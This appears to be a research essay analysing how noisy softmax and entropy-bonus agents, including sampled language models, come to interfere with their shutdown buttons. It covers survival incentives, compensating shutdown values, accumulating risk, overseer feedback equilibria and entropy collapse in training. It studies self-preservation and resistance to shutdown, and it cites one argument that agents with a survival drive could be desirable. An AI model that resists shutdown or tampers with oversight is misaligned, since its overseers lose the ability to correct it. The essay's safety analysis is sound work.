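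Similar behaviour appeared in other settings. A simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A cart balancing a pole swung the pole widely from side to side but kept it from falling. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a four-legged simulated robot using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. A run ended if the robot's body touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up, walk, jump and spin. When they gave it a limited supply of energy, it went directly to a food source and wandered off only after reaching it.

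None of these agents had a shutdown button, and nobody was trying to stop them. But shutdown is also an absorbing state if the agent can do nothing afterwards. The robot experiment is the closest to the zero-reward calculation. It shows that a neural network can learn from the bonus alone to keep itself running.

### How much is being off worth?

These results depend on treating death as a state with no entropy. Kiefer (2025) objects in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that this is only a modelling convention. Physically, a dying organism loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, which increases entropy. Kiefer argues that death "ought to be *attractive*" to an occupancy agent unless the model already separates the agent from its environment.

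The objection is strongest against agents that value unpredictability in the world around them. Kiefer acknowledges that most of the experiments counted only the entropy of the agent's own actions. A dead agent takes no actions. Kiefer is right, though, that the survival drive depends on how the modeller represents death. For an artificial agent, the designers decide what value to give being off.

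Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested how much this value matters. They used an active inference agent, which tries to minimize a cost that rises when it expects outcomes it doesn't prefer or observations that leave it uncertain. It lived in a five-by-five grid with two food sources, either of which might be empty. They compared three costs for running out of energy:

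| Cost of death | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unless its precision is high, it ranks being nearly starved above being well fed |
| 100 | It avoids starvation but still explores |
| 1,382 | It survives much longer but stays in a small part of the grid |

Only the cost of 1,382 matches the agent's preferences elsewhere in the model, where death has a probability of one in a million. The main experiments used 100 because it made the agent both survive and explore. At high precision, the choice of cost made little difference.

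In the same study, an occupancy agent also gave death a value of 0, yet it avoided starvation. Zero has opposite effects on the two agents because the occupancy agent gains value at every step, while the active inference agent can only lose value. Whether a shutdown value of zero draws an agent towards shutdown or away from it therefore depends on what the agent gains or loses at each step it stays on.

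### Should an agent value its ability to choose?

Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as the value of being able to choose. Suppose an agent can either pick an action at random or let a lottery pick for it with the same probabilities. If the agent picks for itself, it can still change its mind, and on this reading the bonus is how much more picking for itself is worth than the lottery. The bonus is largest when the agent spreads its choice over many similar actions, and it approaches zero as one action becomes certain.

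Pitis shows that the exact size of the bonus follows from a few conditions. The most important is that the probability of an agent picking an option depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that option disappeared. With four equally good options and a temperature of 1, the agent loses 0.29 units of value when one is removed. Pitis calls that condition a strong assumption and admits that the conditions don't explain why choice is valuable. Using the soft equation instead of the hard one is "a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose".

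One practical reason to value choice is that an agent may learn something that changes what it should do. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent will learn anything. At a temperature of 1, an agent would give up to 1.39 facts to choose among four identical copies of a database instead of having just one. It would resist shutdown for the same sort of benefit. Pitis describes a way to group near-identical actions and choose more precisely within each group, which would shrink the bonus from copies but not the bonus from actions that really differ.

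Some researchers want agents to have a drive of this kind. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that agents that can die and try to keep their options open may learn to care for others their future depends on. They acknowledge that such an agent "might resist shutdown or correction", but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

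As partial support, they cite an experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues in which an agent could open a fence to let its pet roam. The agent kept the fence open almost all the time when it valued unpredictability in the world, including the pet's movements, as much as the entropy of its own actions. When it valued only that entropy, it left the fence open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed confined. Yet valuing only the entropy of their own actions was enough for agents to survive in the other experiments, so an agent can have a reason to stay on without having any concern for others.

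### Cancelling the bias

Designers who want to keep the bonus could compensate the agent for losing it. In the zero-reward case, shutdown and continuing are equally likely if shutdown has a value of:

K = (1/β) · γ/(1 − γ) · log n

With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, K is about 12.5. The temperature cancelled from the odds, but it doesn't cancel here, because K has to match the size of the bonus. If the temperature doubles and K stays the same, the odds of continuing rise from even to 512 to 1. Other changes also upset the balance:

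| Change | Value needed | Odds if K stays at 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | Even |
| 5 actions instead of 4 | 14.5 | 7 to 1 for continuing |
| 3 actions instead of 4 | 9.9 | 13 to 1 for shutting down |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 26.3 | About 1 million to 1 for continuing |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 5.5 | 1,024 to 1 for shutting down |

As with the shutdown reward of Soares and colleagues, a K that is too high or too low gives the agent a reason to interfere. A fixed K also fails if the run has a deadline. At a temperature of 1, an agent that doesn't discount needs a K of 12.5 when it has nine steps left and four actions at each. When five steps remain, the same K makes shutdown 256 times as likely as continuing.

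Once the agent has a real task, it favours some actions over others, so each choice has less entropy than log n and K can no longer be calculated from the number of actions alone. K must then equal the discounted bonus the agent still expects to collect, which varies by situation. Designers would have to recalculate K whenever the agent gained a new tool or its training changed how evenly it chose.

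Sometimes no finite K is enough. Pitis gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one that loses 25 units but doubles the weight of everything that follows. Always taking the safe action is the best plan and is worth 20. But if the agent's precision is below about 0.38, its chance of taking the risky action makes the soft value grow without limit. Pitis rules out such cases by also requiring that the far future eventually stop mattering.

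Another approach is to measure entropy relative to an even choice, by subtracting log n from the entropy at every step, where n is the number of available actions. The bonus then can't be positive, so the agent can't accumulate it by staying on. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried this in their four-room grid, and the agent died very quickly because it no longer had a reason to avoid death. They note that this result depends on counting only the actions available in each situation. If the calculation subtracts the same amount everywhere, including after death, the agent again prefers to stay alive.

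With a real task, this method overcorrects slightly. When an agent picks the better database 73% of the time, its choice has 0.11 less entropy than an even choice, so at a temperature of 1 the agent loses 0.11 units. These losses add up over a long run and give the agent a small reason to shut down. A simpler solution is to let the agent choose by softmax but value its future by reward alone. It would still behave randomly, but the randomness would give it no reason to stay on.

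## When do small chances of interference become large or sudden?

In a single decision, a softmax agent's chance of interfering with its button changes gradually with its incentives, and it stays small if interfering is much worse for the agent than leaving the button alone. But an agent may make this decision thousands of times, have many ways to interfere, or work under people who react to what it does. Any of these can make interference common overall, and people's reactions can also make the chance of it rise suddenly.

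### Repeated decisions

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of permanently disabling its button each time it makes a decision. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it has disabled the button after n decisions is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This passes 50% at the 693rd decision and reaches 63% after 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the agent makes a new random choice at each decision, but training might instead give each agent a random goal that it keeps. If one agent in a thousand gets a goal that favours disabling the button, that agent disables it at the first opportunity and the others never do. The risk stays at 0.1% however many decisions follow. In an intermediate case, half of all agents have a 0.2% chance of disabling the button at each decision, and the other half never disable it.

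| Decisions | New randomness each time | Half the agents at 0.2%, half at zero | One goal, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | 0.1% |

Researchers who tested a large number of agents once each would find the same rate of interference in all three cases. Observing each agent over many decisions would help tell the cases apart. An agent that keeps one goal and has left its button alone once will leave it alone again in the same circumstances. If the agent's randomness is drawn anew for each decision, even a thousand safe decisions don't lower the chance that it will interfere next time.

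Running many agents raises the same issue. If a thousand agents each draw their own goal, and each has a 0.1% chance of disabling its button, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If they are copies that share a single draw, there is a 0.1% chance that they all disable their buttons, and otherwise none does. The average number of disabled buttons is one in both cases, but losing a thousand buttons at once would probably be much harder to recover from.

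Designers can fairly easily offset the risk that repeated decisions add for a softmax agent by making Leave better than Prevent by a wider margin. An agent with a precision of 1 chooses Prevent 0.1% of the time if Leave is better by 6.9 units. Doubling that margin to 13.8 units reduces the rate to about one in a million, which brings the total risk over 1,000 decisions back to 0.1%. Each further tenfold increase in the number of decisions requires only another 2.3 units. But this relies on the softmax error rate falling exponentially as the margin grows. A constant-error agent that acts at random 0.2% of the time also interferes 0.1% of the time, and widening the margin doesn't reduce that rate.

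Risk also stops accumulating if people can repair the button. Let q be the chance that the agent disables a working button in a given step, and r the chance that people repair a disabled one. If the button is out of action for a share s of the time, then in the long run breakdowns and repairs must balance:

(1 − s) · q = s · r, which gives s = q/(q + r)

With q at 0.1% and r at 10%, the button is out of action 1% of the time. If people are slower to notice and r is only 1%, this rises to 9%. Repair helps much less against an agent with a fixed goal of disabling its button, because the agent disables it again at the next step. With r at 10%, that agent's button is out of action 91% of the time unless people replace the agent.

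These shares also understate the danger if the agent interferes mainly when people are about to press. A softmax agent may well do this, because Prevent has the most effect when a press is otherwise likely.

### Many ways to interfere

Under softmax, having m equally good ways to interfere, rather than one, multiplies the odds of interference by m. Suppose an agent with one method chooses it over Leave 1% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 99. With twenty such methods, the odds are 20 to 99, and the agent interferes 17% of the time. With a hundred, it interferes about half the time. Having m methods has the same effect on the odds as making a single method better by log(m)/β, where β is the agent's precision. For twenty methods and a precision of 1, that is about 3 units.

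Adding ways to leave the button alone makes interference less likely. If the agent also has twenty equally good ways to do its task, its rate of interference returns to 1%. A new tool therefore makes a softmax agent more likely to interfere only if it increases the number of ways to interfere by a larger proportion than the number of ways to do the task.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu described a problem with this kind of counting, which Pitis notes became known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. A commuter takes a train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. We would expect the blue bus to take passengers only from the red one, leaving the train with 50%. Softmax instead gives each of the three options a third, so the train's share falls. The ten paraphrases in Pitis's example take probability from the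 one distinct response in the same way.

Pitis's suggested remedy is nested logit, a model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978. It puts similar options into groups, called nests. The agent chooses a nest and then an option within it, and each choice has its own precision. If β is the precision within a nest and μ is the precision between nests, the probabilities are:

P(a, given its nest) ∝ exp(β · u(a))

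P(nest) ∝ exp(μ · V), where V = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · u(a)), summing over the options in the nest

For a nest of m equally good options with utility u, V is u + log(m)/β. The extra options therefore multiply the odds of choosing the nest by m^(μ/β), compared with m under ordinary softmax. When μ equals β, the two models are the same. When μ is much smaller than β, duplicates hardly matter. If Leave is in a nest by itself and a single method has a 1% chance, the chance of interference is:

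| μ/β | 1 method | 5 methods | 20 methods | 100 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 1% | 4.8% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Near 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The right ratio depends on where the agent's errors come from. If the agent sometimes overestimates how much it would gain by staying on, that error makes every method look better, and the methods belong in one nest. If it misjudges each method separately, perhaps by underestimating how much effort one particular script would take to write, then every extra method is another chance for a mistake. Two scripts that block the same signal are probably like the two buses, while writing a script and misleading an engineer are less alike.

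Pitis proposes testing whether softmax applies by checking whether the odds between two actions change when other actions are added. At a shutdown button, researchers could offer Leave and one script, then add a second, nearly identical script. A softmax agent's odds of choosing Leave over the first script stay the same. If those odds roughly double because the second script takes its probability mainly from the first, the agent is treating the two scripts as one option.

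### When the overseer reacts

The chance that people press the off-switch may depend on how the agent behaves. People who expect an agent to interfere might press the switch more readily, which would give the agent more reason to interfere.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced a standard way to analyse noisy players who respond to one another. Each player is more likely to choose options with higher expected utility, given how the others choose, and expects the others to behave in the same noisy way. In a quantal response equilibrium, these expectations are correct. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one exists. In the softmax version, as the noise vanishes, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which every player's choice is an exact best response to the others.

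A game can have more than one equilibrium at the same precision. Goeree and colleagues give an example in which two people each choose high or low effort. Each person loses 0.4 per unit of their own effort and gains 1 per unit of the lower of the two efforts. At a fairly high precision, there are three equilibria. In one, both people nearly always choose high effort, and in another, both nearly always choose low effort. In the third, each chooses high effort about 37% of the time, but this equilibrium is unstable because any small departure from it grows. At a low enough precision, only one equilibrium is left.

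A simplified shutdown example works in the same way. Suppose the agent can choose only Leave or Prevent, and that the overseer follows a fixed rule. If the overseer expects the agent to interfere at a rate of x, the chance of a press after Leave is:

g = 0.2 + 0.6x

The chance of a press after Prevent is always 0.1. If the agent has a stake of 5 and interfering costs 2, the advantage of Prevent over Leave is:

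(0.1 + 0.6x) · 5 − 2 = 3x − 1.5

Choosing Prevent loses the agent 1.5 units if the overseer expects no interference, because the overseer then rarely presses the off-switch, but gains the agent 1.5 units if the overseer expects constant interference. The table shows how often the agent actually interferes under different overseer expectations.

| Expected rate | Chance of a press after Leave | Actual rate, precision 1 | Actual rate, precision 2 |
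|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| 30% | 38% | 35% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 65% | 77% |
| 90% | 74% | 77% | 92% |

An equilibrium is a rate at which the expected and actual figures match. At a precision of 1, the only equilibrium is 50%. At a precision of 2, there are three, at about 7%, 50% and 93%.

The middle equilibrium at a precision of 2 is a tipping point. If the overseer starts by expecting a 45% interference rate, the agent interferes 43% of the time. As the overseer adjusts, the rate falls to 39%, then 34%, and reaches 7% after ten rounds. If the overseer instead starts by expecting 55%, with the same agent, stake and button, the rate climbs to 93%.

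*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves that a general condition rules this out. If precision times feedback strength is below 2, there is only one equilibrium, and repeated adjustment leads to it from any starting point. With two options, feedback strength is half the change in Prevent's advantage as x goes from 0 to 1. The feedback strength in the example is 1.5, so there is only one equilibrium at any precision below 4/3.

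The proof uses Nair's limit on how sharply softmax can respond. At a precision of 1, this limit means that each round of adjustment leaves at most 75% of the distance to the equilibrium. Older tests required the product to be below 1, so in this example they would guarantee a single equilibrium only at precisions below 2/3.

For the button, a single equilibrium is guaranteed when β · D · k < 4, where β is the agent's precision, D is the stake, and k is the amount by which the overseer's expectations can raise the chance of a press, here 0.6. A larger stake therefore makes the agent more likely to interfere and also lowers the precision below which a single equilibrium is guaranteed. If the stake doubled to 10, that threshold would fall to 2/3. If the overseer reacted half as strongly, the threshold would double.

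Even below the threshold, feedback makes the agent more sensitive to its incentives. At a precision of 1, raising the cost from 2 to 2.05 would reduce interference from 50% to 48.8% if the overseer's expectations stayed fixed. Once the overseer adjusts to the lower rate, interference falls to 45%, a drop about four times as large.

### Jumps that don't reverse

Above the threshold, a tiny change in conditions can have a large effect on how often the agent interferes. Suppose an agent with a precision of 2 interferes 7% of the time when the cost of interfering is 2. As the cost gradually falls, the rate rises slowly until the cost reaches about 1.79, where the low equilibrium disappears and the only remaining equilibrium is at 96%.

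| Cost | Equilibrium, starting from a low rate | Equilibrium, starting from a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.21 | 4% | 4% |
| 2.20 | 4% | 82% |
| 2.00 | 7% | 93% |
| 1.80 | 18% | 96% |
| 1.79 | 96% | 96% |

If the overseer's expectations were fixed, reducing the cost by 0.01 could raise the rate by at most half a percentage point. With feedback, reducing it from 1.80 to 1.79 eventually raises the rate from 18% to 96%. Raising the cost back to 2 only lowers the rate to 93%, because the overseer now expects interference. Designers would have to raise the cost to 2.21 to return to the low equilibrium.

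This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) describes it in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. As the players' precisions change, the number of equilibria switches between one and three, and players near a point where the number switches can drop suddenly to a worse equilibrium. Slowly restoring their original precisions may not return them to the equilibrium they left.

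Wolpert and colleagues also show that, because of hysteresis, gradually taxing the players and then removing the taxes can leave both of them better off. A tax scales down a player's utilities, which under softmax has the same effect as lowering that player's precision. Similarly, temporarily making an agent's choices noisier can make it safer even after the extra noise is removed. Suppose the cost is 2.05, the precision is 2, and the agent is stuck at the high equilibrium, where its interference rate is 92%. If designers reduce the precision to 1, the rate settles at 45%. This is below the tipping point of about 55% at the original precision, so when they restore the precision, the rate falls to 6%.

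Checking how exact maximizers would behave would reveal this kind of trouble in the button example, because they too have an equilibrium with no interference and another with constant interference. But the check can miss it in other games. Harris, McCallum and Harre (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, found that some games with a single Nash equilibrium, and so only one equilibrium for exact maximizers, have several softmax equilibria for noisy players at intermediate precisions. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does.

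### Overseers who make interference less rewarding

Feedback produces several equilibria in the button example because the overseer reacts to expected interference in a way that makes interfering more advantageous. An overseer could instead respond by guarding the button more closely. Suppose g stays at 0.5, giving an influence of 0.4, and the cost of interfering is 1 + 2x. The advantage of Prevent is then 1 − 2x, which falls as the expected rate rises. Wang's results imply that this system has only one equilibrium at any precision, and with these numbers it is an interference rate of 50%. If the cost started at 3 instead of 1, an agent with a precision of 3 would interfere only 4% of the time.

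Behaviour may not settle at an equilibrium even when there is only one. Suppose the cost is the original 1 + 2x, the precision is 3, and the overseer always expects the previous round's rate of interference. After a round with a lot of interference, the overseer guards the button so closely that the agent almost stops interfering. The overseer then relaxes so much that the agent starts again, and the rate ends up alternating between 7% and 93%. If the overseer instead moves its expectation only halfway towards the latest rate each round, the rate settles at 50%.

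### Agents that react to each other

Agents can also make one another less willing to accept oversight. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond imagine two countries whose AI systems have each detected a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or shut down. Shutting down is worth nothing to it, and its other payoffs depend on what the other system does:

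| | Other acts | Other waits | Other shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the other system has shut down, waiting is best, so Agrawal and colleagues count each system as willing to defer when alone. But if each expects the other to act, acting is best for both. Exact maximizers therefore have two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and one in which both act.

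Suppose the systems in this example choose by softmax. We ignore the option of shutting down, which they would almost never choose. If each expects the other to act without approval with probability p, the advantage of acting over waiting is 3p − 2. At a precision of 1, there is one equilibrium, in which each system acts 20% of the time. At a precision of 4, there are two stable equilibria, one in which each system acts 0.03% of the time and another in which each acts 98% of the time.

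Testing one system alone would miss the second equilibrium. With the other system shut down, raising the precision from 1 to 4 reduces the tested system's chance of acting without approval from 27% to 2%, so it looks safer at the higher precision.

Larger groups can behave the same way. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) models people whose noisy choices depend on what others choose, and finds several equilibria once that influence exceeds a threshold. Brock and Durlauf suggest that the model helps explain large differences in behaviour between groups. In the button example, x could be the share of agents in a large group that interfere, with one overseer who treats them all alike. At a precision of 2, two groups of identical agents could then settle at 7% and 93% interfering because their overseers started with different expectations.

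## Is a sampled language model a softmax agent?

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, samples one token and repeats. A softmax agent uses the same formula, but a language model's scores need not be utilities, so its sampling temperature can't be assumed to be the agent's noise. We can write any set of nonzero probabilities as a softmax by using their logarithms as the scores. A sampled model is a softmax agent in the sense of the earlier sections only if its scores rise in proportion to what it would gain.

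Nothing about a language model's network guarantees that the model will choose like a softmax agent. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, proved that a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can closely approximate many decision rules, including Thompson sampling, which breaks Luce's condition. They also trained models to consult tools before guessing a hidden answer, and different training rewards produced different decision rules.

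### The softmax that training aims at

Training offers a better reason to expect softmax behaviour. Developers often train a model to earn a reward while penalizing it for departing from a reference policy, which is usually the model that training started from. The model then maximizes:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − (1/β) · Σ π(y) · log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here y is a whole response, r(y) is its reward, and π(y) and π₀(y) are its probabilities under the new model and the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. Its weight, 1/β, is the penalty coefficient.

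At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. Giving slightly more probability to y changes the total at a rate of:

r(y) − (1/β) · (log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1)

This rate must therefore be the same for every response, which means that:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y))

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as a way of updating beliefs. The reference supplies the prior probabilities and the reward supplies the evidence. For a model that can interfere with its button or leave it alone, the log-odds are:

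log [π(interfere)/π(leave)] = log [π₀(interfere)/π₀(leave)] + β · (reward advantage of interfering)

If the reference is equally likely to interfere or not, this is ordinary softmax. Otherwise, the choice is also weighted toward the option the reference takes more often. Suppose the reference interferes 0.01% of the time and interfering earns 5 more units of reward. At a coefficient of 1, the odds of interfering rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so the model interferes about 1.5% of the time. The table shows the rate for other references and coefficients, with the same reward advantage of 5.

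| Rate in the reference | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 11% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 92% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

As with utility and precision, only the ratio of the reward scale to the coefficient matters.

When neither has a stake in the outcome, an ordinary softmax agent interferes two thirds of the time, but a model trained with the penalty interferes as often as its reference does, which may be almost never.

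*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that subtracting a KL penalty is the same as adding the entropy of the model's choice plus the average log-probability of that choice under the reference. With a uniform reference over n options, this sum is the entropy minus log n, the corrected bonus from earlier, so the penalty doesn't create the incentive to stay on that a plain entropy bonus does.

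The formula has two limitations as a model of shutdown behaviour. It describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. Also, r(y) is the reward that developers gave for a response, which may differ from what the model would lose by being shut down. If training never included a shutdown button, the model's behaviour when it encounters one depends on how it generalizes, which the formula does not describe.

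### Two temperatures that can work in opposite directions

The user's temperature setting, T, divides every token's score before the softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model decides whether to interfere with its button by sampling a single token, and at a temperature of 1 it chooses "interfere" 10% of the time and "leave" 90%. The odds of interfering are then 1 to 9. They fall to 1 to 81 at a temperature of 0.5, which is a rate of 1.2%, and rise to 1 to 3 at a temperature of 2, which is a rate of 25%.

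Lowering the temperature makes the model choose its most likely option more often. If it interferes 60% of the time at temperature 1, it does so 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1.

The penalty coefficient is also a kind of temperature, but it scales only the reward's part of the log-odds, whereas the user's sampling temperature scales the reference's part too. Lowering either one makes the model less random in some sense, but they can move the rate of interference in opposite directions. In the example with a 0.01% reference, the log-odds of interfering are −9.2 from the reference plus 5 from the reward, or −4.2, which gives a rate of 1.5%. If the user halves the sampling temperature, the log-odds double to −8.4 and the rate falls to 0.02%. If the developer halves the penalty coefficient instead, only the reward's part doubles, so the log-odds become −9.2 + 10, or about 0.8,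 and the rate rises to 69%.

### Cooling tokens and cooling whole responses

When an output is longer than one token, as most are, the user's setting no longer acts on the decision as a whole. Suppose a response begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. There are ten equally likely endings after "A" and only one after "B". Each complete response beginning with "A" then has a probability of 6%, and the one beginning with "B" has a probability of 40%.

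Sampling at a low temperature sharpens each token separately. It favours A, the likelier first token, and leaves the ten endings equally likely. Cooling the distribution over whole responses favours B, the likeliest complete response. This is how often the response begins with A:

| Temperature | Cooling token by token | Cooling whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 79% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
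| 0.25 | 84% | 0.5% |

Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods differ in general. Token-by-token cooling weights a token by adding up the probabilities of all the responses that could follow and then raising the sum to a power. Whole-response cooling raises each probability to the power before adding them up, so a token that leads to many unlikely responses gets less weight. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the condition for the two to agree. Token-by-token cooling rescales the probabilities at every step, and the product of these rescaling factors must be the same for every possible response. In the example, at a temperature of 0.5, the factor for the endings is 0.1 after A and 1 after B, so the two methods' odds differ by a factor of ten.

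The problem of paraphrases arises here too. If A begins ten differently worded ways to interfere and B is the only way to leave the button alone, lowering the temperature the user sets makes interference more common, even though leaving the button alone is the most likely single response.

The penalized-reward formula is a softmax over whole responses, so even a model trained exactly to its optimum follows it only at a sampling temperature of 1. Changing the temperature generally doesn't produce a softmax in reward over whole responses with a different precision.

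Cooling whole responses directly takes a lot of computation because the probability of a token then depends on everything that could come after it. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly choosing a random point in a response, rewriting everything after that point, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to how probable the whole response is. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates that this takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on a set of mathematics problems. Base models sampled this way, with no further training, nearly matched models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and outperformed them on a coding test. This fits the view that reinforcement learning works largely by sharpening the distribution over whole responses. If so, a model trained this way is more precise than its sampling temperature suggests.

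### When the reasoning settles the decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the action may be nearly settled before the token that names it. Suppose a model's reasoning favours interfering 10% of the time, and the model then follows its conclusion, whichever it is, 99.9% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 for the final token alone leaves the rate of interference at 10%, and raising it to 2 increases the rate only to about 12%. If the whole decision had been made at the final token, the rates would have been 1.2% and 25%.

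Users normally apply the temperature to the reasoning as well, but its effect there depends on how the reasoning branches. If the model interferes only when its reasoning takes a certain turn at each of four forks, and it takes that turn 56.2% of the time at each, the overall rate is again 10%. Lowering the temperature now makes interference more likely, because the model slightly favours the turn towards interference at every fork.

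| Sampling temperature | One fork, 10% | Four forks, 56.2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 15% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

Researchers can't infer the direction of the effect from the overall rate, so to predict it they would have to know where the reasoning branches.

There is some evidence that reasoning depends heavily on a few tokens. Karan and Du point to earlier work on "pivotal tokens", which strongly influence whether an answer is correct. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) cites a similar finding that a small minority of high-entropy tokens act as forks in the reasoning. These studies concern getting answers right, not decisions about shutdown, but a model's reasoning about its button presumably has forks too.

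If the forks determine the model's goal, and it then pursues that goal almost without error, its noise is closer to random goals than to softmax. Its behavior might then change very little with how much influence it has over the button. If the forks instead determine its estimate of how large the benefits of interfering are, it could behave more like an agent that misjudges its options.

### Does the randomness last?

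Reward training tends to remove a model's noise, along with any safety that depended on the noise. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. The penalty prevents this, but weakening it never lowers the expected reward, because Pitis's proof that noise never improves performance extends to a general class of convex penalties that includes KL divergence. Developers who tune the penalty's coefficient for reward alone therefore have a reason to make it small.

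The way training works adds to the pressure. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized learner that adjusts its softmax scores in the direction that raises expected reward. For two outcomes i and j, they show that:

d/dt log (pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two answers each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a third earns nothing and has a probability of 20%. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the terms on the right are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more likely answer's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. This drift slows as the bad answer becomes rare. Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty counteracts the drift without removing its cause,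 and suggest dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

The same feedback slows the growth of rare behaviour. If a model can only interfere or leave the button alone, and interfering earns more, the log-odds of interfering grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current rate of interference. They grow about 900 times faster when p is 10% than when it is 0.01%. In practice the model must also interfere at least once during training before the reward can reinforce interference. A reference that almost never interferes may therefore protect the button for longer than the penalized-reward formula implies.

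Researchers have measured the loss of randomness in reasoning models, which developers often train on problems that a program can check. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the entropy of the models' token choices dropped sharply early in training unless the researchers intervened. Performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

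R = −a · e^H + b

Here a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero. According to Cui and colleagues, entropy falls when the tokens that the model already favours also do better than average, as they did through most of training.

Later work reports the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If every token were a choice between two options and entropy were measured in nats, the probability of the less likely option would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%. *STARE* (2026) reports that a higher sampling temperature during training only delays the collapse.

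Training can avoid this loss of entropy. Many training methods use clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the limit on increases lowers entropy, the limit on decreases raises it, and suitable limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. *Long-MDR* (2026) treats falling entropy as a problem only if the reward has also stopped rising, in which case its training procedure returns to an earlier version of the model and continues with a stronger entropy bonus.

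Average entropy is also a poor guide to any one decision. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* points out that the average mixes reasoning with formatting, and successful attempts with failed ones. In its comparison of training methods, the ranking by performance did not follow the ranking by entropy. A model with low average entropy could still be close to 50/50 on the button decision. A model could also keep varying its wording long after its decisions had become fixed. This could happen if it became confident too early at a few important decision points, which *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among the proposed causes of collapse.

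### Would an agent keep its own noise?

Even if developers preserved the noise, an agent might want to get rid of it. For example, if a softmax agent has a stake of 10 and the usual values of f, g and h (10%, 50% and 90%), and its future is worth nothing after shutdown, its expected utility is 6.0 at a precision of 0.1 and 8.9 at a precision of 1. Becoming ten times as precise would therefore gain it 2.9 units of expected utility on a single decision about the button.

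A noisy agent doesn't reliably act on this, because the noise also affects this choice. When offered a free and lasting increase in precision, it accepts 57% of the time. But once precise, it accepts an offer to become noisy again only 5% of the time. An agent that received such offers at every step, and considered only its next decision about the button, would spend about 92% of its time in the precise state.

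An agent that errs can also reduce its noise without changing any setting, by answering the same question many times and acting on the majority answer. If a language model chooses Prevent over Leave in 60% of its answers, the majority of 101 independently sampled answers will be Prevent about 98% of the time.

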